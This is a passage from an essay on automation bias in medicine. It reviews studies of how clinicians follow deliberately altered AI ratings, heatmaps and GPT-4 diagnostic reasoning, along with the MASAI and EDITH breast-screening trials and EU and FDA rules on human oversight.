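A more recent experiment found the opposite about heatmaps. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes how Filippo Pesapane's group in Milan had six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms three times, at least a month apart: once without AI, once with an AI rating, and once with the rating and a heatmap. The researchers had shifted 30% of the ratings by one category without telling the radiologists. When radiologists saw an altered rating before making their own decision, they followed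 it in 36.1% of cases without a heatmap and 17.8% with one.

Pesapane's heatmaps may have worked better because of how the researchers created the errors. If they changed only the rating and kept the program's original heatmap, the heatmap would sometimes have contradicted the false rating. Jabbour's heatmaps came from the same faulty model as the prediction, as they would in practice. Breast radiologists are also probably better than hospital physicians at judging whether a highlighted area matters.

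The order of the readings is another problem. The heatmaps came in the last phase, when the radiologists were reading the same mammograms for the third time and had already seen the altered ratings once. Some of the improvement may therefore not be due to the heatmaps.

Pesapane's experiment also bears on the advice to read first and look at the computer's answer afterwards. In half of the altered cases, the radiologists gave their own rating before seeing the AI's. When these cases had no heatmaps, the radiologists changed a correct rating to the AI's wrong one 33.9% of the time. The rate was almost the same when they saw the AI's rating first, but that rate is not limited to changes from correct to wrong. This difference makes it even harder to argue that reading first protected them, although AuntMinnieEurope's account of the study recommends an unaided first reading as a safeguard.

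Other studies found little or no benefit from explanations. The 2026 review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw an AI prediction, and to 88.5% when they also saw which areas had influenced it, but the second increase could be due to chance. In the radiography experiment, the heatmap alone lowered accuracy from 65.9% to 57.6% on X-rays that showed an abnormality (p = 0.015).

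Dratsch's group suggested displaying the program's confidence, according to TechTarget's *Automation Bias May Impair Radiologist Performance on Mammograms*. This would help only if the program were less confident when it was wrong. In the radiography experiment, the program reported 99.3% confidence in one of its wrong diagnoses.

### Advice from language models

A language model can produce an argument for its diagnosis, which no ECG machine could do. The argument might make a mistake easier to spot, because a doctor can check each step against the patient's details, but it might also make the mistake more convincing.

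*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial conducted in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. Forty-four physicians diagnosed six written cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT's recommendations. All had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Half received recommendations without errors, while the other half received recommendations into which the researchers had inserted errors for three of the six cases.

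The physicians with error-free recommendations named the correct diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% in the other group. The adjusted difference was 18.3 points (95% confidence interval 10.0 to 26.6). Only half of the second group's recommendations contained errors, so if the groups did equally well on the rest, the difference on the cases with errors must have been about twice as large. NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who did was probably larger still.

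The trial shows that this course was not enough to protect physicians. It can't show whether the course helped, because it included no untrained physicians for comparison. No group worked without ChatGPT either, so the difference again includes the loss of good advice.

In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 published cases either unaided or with one of three kinds of output from the language model GPT-4. They left the model's own mistakes in the output.

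| GPT-4's output | GPT-4's accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no help | Wrong diagnoses that radiologists followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis, with little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 points (not significant) | 25 to 31% |
| Five ranked diagnoses with short reasons | 65% for the first, 80% for any of the five | 2.5 points (not significant) | 63 to 80% |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points (p = 0.001) | 30% |

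(The ranges depend on whether GPT-4's explanation was itself correct.)

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps physicians identify the model's errors. The last column doesn't support this, because radiologists followed about as many wrong diagnoses with the reasoning as with almost no explanation. Much of the advantage may have come from better advice, since GPT-4 was right on one more case when it wrote out its reasoning. When the researchers kept only the cases that GPT-4 got right in every format or wrong in every format, the reasoning had no significant effect. But it still had an advantage in a regression that adjusted for GPT-4's accuracy, so it may have made radiologists more willing to accept correct diagnoses.

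The list of five is also relevant to the proposal from Brno that ECG machines should print several diagnoses. Radiologists who saw a list chose GPT-4's first diagnosis in most of the seven cases where it was wrong, even though the right answer was further down the list in three of them. The wrong diagnoses differed between formats, and those on the lists may have been more plausible. But a list does not guarantee that doctors will weigh the alternatives.

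*Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* likewise found that showing a model's reasoning did not reduce the effect of its biased answers on physicians. The estimate is extremely imprecise, with a confidence interval for the odds ratio of about 7 to nearly 7,000.

Physicians can also underuse a language model. In a randomized trial, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), access to GPT-4 did not significantly change physicians' scores. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reports that they averaged 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Training that only made such physicians more suspicious of the model could prevent more correct diagnoses than it added.

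### How a screening programme can improve anyway

The Swedish MASAI trial, the largest test of AI in breast screening, had a much better outcome than the American studies of CAD by Fenton and Lehman. It randomly assigned about 106,000 women to either the usual reading by two radiologists or reading with AI. According to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*, the AI sorted mammograms into those needing one radiologist and those needing two. It also helped radiologists detect cancer.

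| | With AI | Two readers without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Interval cancers are cancers diagnosed after a negative screening and before the next one is due, or within two years. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the trial's final results in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The interval cancer rate with AI was no worse than without it, within the margin the researchers had set in advance, and sensitivity rose significantly (p = 0.031). Sánchez adds that AI cut the number of readings by 44%. The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer or how many of the additional cancers detected would never have caused harm.

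This success is compatible with strong automation bias, as an invented example shows. Suppose 1,000 women have breast cancer and the AI marks 850 of the cancers. Without AI, readers would find 80% of those 850 and 40% of the other 150, or 680 + 60 = 740. With AI, they find 90% of the marked cancers but only 20% of the unmarked ones, or 765 + 30 = 795. Sensitivity rises from 74% to 79.5%, close to the change in MASAI, but readers miss half of the unmarked cancers they would have found without AI.

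A health service would be right to choose the AI in this example. But the overall gain would hide 30 women whose cancers the readers missed because of the AI, and a hospital that could prevent those errors would do better still. MASAI can't show whether the AI caused any such errors, because it compared two complete ways of running a programme. Its design may have made them more likely for some women, since only one human reader would have checked a mammogram showing cancer if the AI had given it a low score.

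The stored mammograms could help to answer the question. Researchers could run the AI on the mammograms of women screened without it, identify the cancers it would have missed, and compare how often radiologists found such cancers in the two groups. That would provide an unaided control under real working conditions, though the analysis would have to allow for the different numbers of readers. MASAI is probably too small for this comparison, with about 420 cancers in one group and 360 in the other. If the AI missed one in ten, there would be only about 40 in each group to compare.

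England's National Health Service has just begun recruiting for a larger trial, EDITH, which will invite nearly 700,000 women, according to The Cancer Letter's *NHS launches world’s largest AI-assisted breast cancer screening trial* (2026). CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reports that it will run for three years and cost £10 million. If cancer is about as common as in the British CADET II trial, roughly 5,000 of the 700,000 women would have it. An AI that missed one in ten of those cancers would miss about 500. If half of the women with missed cancers had readers without AI, that would be enough to detect a drop of 15 percentage points in the share of these cancers that readers found when using AI.

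### Why a more accurate tool is harder to doubt

A more accurate tool gives wrong advice less often, so users have fewer chances to learn when to doubt it. Suppose a doctor carefully checks 20 ECGs to decide how far to trust a new program. If the program is right 90% of the time, the chance that all 20 printouts are correct is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. If it is right 99% of the time, the chance is 0.99²⁰, or about 82%. A doctor who found no errors in those 20 printouts might well stop checking.

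In Tsai's experiment, wrong printouts lowered the residents' accuracy from 57% to 48%.

| Program's accuracy | Wrong printouts | How the doctor responds | Correct readings lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100 | Like Tsai's residents | 9 |
| 95% | 50 | Copies every printout | about 29 |
| 99% | 10 | Copies every printout | about 6 |

When the program is wrong, a doctor who always copies it loses all of the 57% of readings that he or she would otherwise have got right. Improving the program's accuracy from 90% to 95% could therefore triple the number of correct readings lost, if it led doctors to copy everything. At 99%, the program makes so few errors that even complete deference does less harm in total. For a patient whose printout is wrong, though, complete deference is as dangerous at 99% as at 95%.

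Copying would still make a doctor like this more accurate overall. Tsai's residents were right only a little over half the time unaided, and copying a program that is right on 95% of ECGs would make them right on 95%. According to Medical Economics, an August 2026 essay in *JAMA* takes this argument further, concluding that where AI alone is consistently better than people alone, it is also better than people working with AI. On that view, once a tool is good enough, automation bias matters little and the greater danger is doctors overruling the tool.

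Machine-learning programs may not perform consistently across settings. The radiography program had done well on the images its developers tested it on, but Sánchez cites a sepsis warning system, already in use in hospitals, that did poorly when outside researchers tested it. It scored 0.63 at telling patients with sepsis from those without, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Clinicians who have learned to trust a program in one hospital, or on one kind of patient, may keep trusting it where it is less reliable. The CAD readers in the 2004 experiment did much the same when the share of correctly prompted cancers fell without warning.

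People seem to become warier of a tool that is often wrong. After three examinations with the 57% accurate program, the radiographers' and students' average trust fell by 0.7 points on a scale from 0 to 5, although nobody had told them the right answers. An excellent tool would have given them much less reason for suspicion. Jeremy Wolfe, who studies visual search at Harvard, told Diagnostic Imaging (2025) that people miss more cancers as cancer becomes rarer. A program's errors may also be harder to catch when they are rare, even for someone who is still looking for them.

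Long use could also weaken the skills that users need to catch an error. Sánchez reports a study of colonoscopy, an examination in which doctors look for growths that can turn into bowel cancer. After AI became routine, doctors found such growths in 22.4% of examinations done without it, down from 28.4% before. This was a single before-and-after comparison, so a change in patients or staff could explain the drop. But a decline in skill would increase the harm from the tool's errors, and an experiment lasting an afternoon cannot measure that effect.

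### What European and American rules require

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, mentions automation bias by name. Companies that supply high-risk AI systems must design them so that people can oversee them effectively, which includes being able to understand the system's limits, remain aware that they may rely on it too much, and disregard its output when necessary. The Act set August 2027 as the start date for these duties for AI in medical devices, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay until as late as August 2028.

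Awareness alone is a weak safeguard. Spending 20 hours learning about the failings of language models did not fully protect the physicians in Pakistan. In Skitka's second NASA study, explaining the two kinds of error reduced commission errors but not omission errors. The duty to design for oversight could achieve more if regulators asked for evidence that typical users catch the system's mistakes.

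American law relies more on clinicians' ability to check the advice. Some decision support software is exempt from regulation as a medical device if clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they need not rely mainly on the software. Programs that analyse medical images or ECG signals do not qualify for this exemption. The University of Michigan's account of Jabbour's experiment notes that the FDA had called on developers to make their models' logic open to review. However, clinicians who can review the basis for advice may not do so, or may not recognise a fault if they do. Many of the medical students in the prescribing experiment never opened the page that contradicted a false alert, and Jabbour's clinicians followed the model even when they saw heatmaps highlighting irrelevant bones.

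In its 2022 guidance on this exemption, the FDA warned that automation bias was more likely when software gave a single answer instead of a list of options. A January 2026 revision was more permissive about single recommendations where only one option is clinically appropriate. The evidence for preferring lists is weak, since Spitzer's radiologists followed wrong advice most often when it was at the top of a list.
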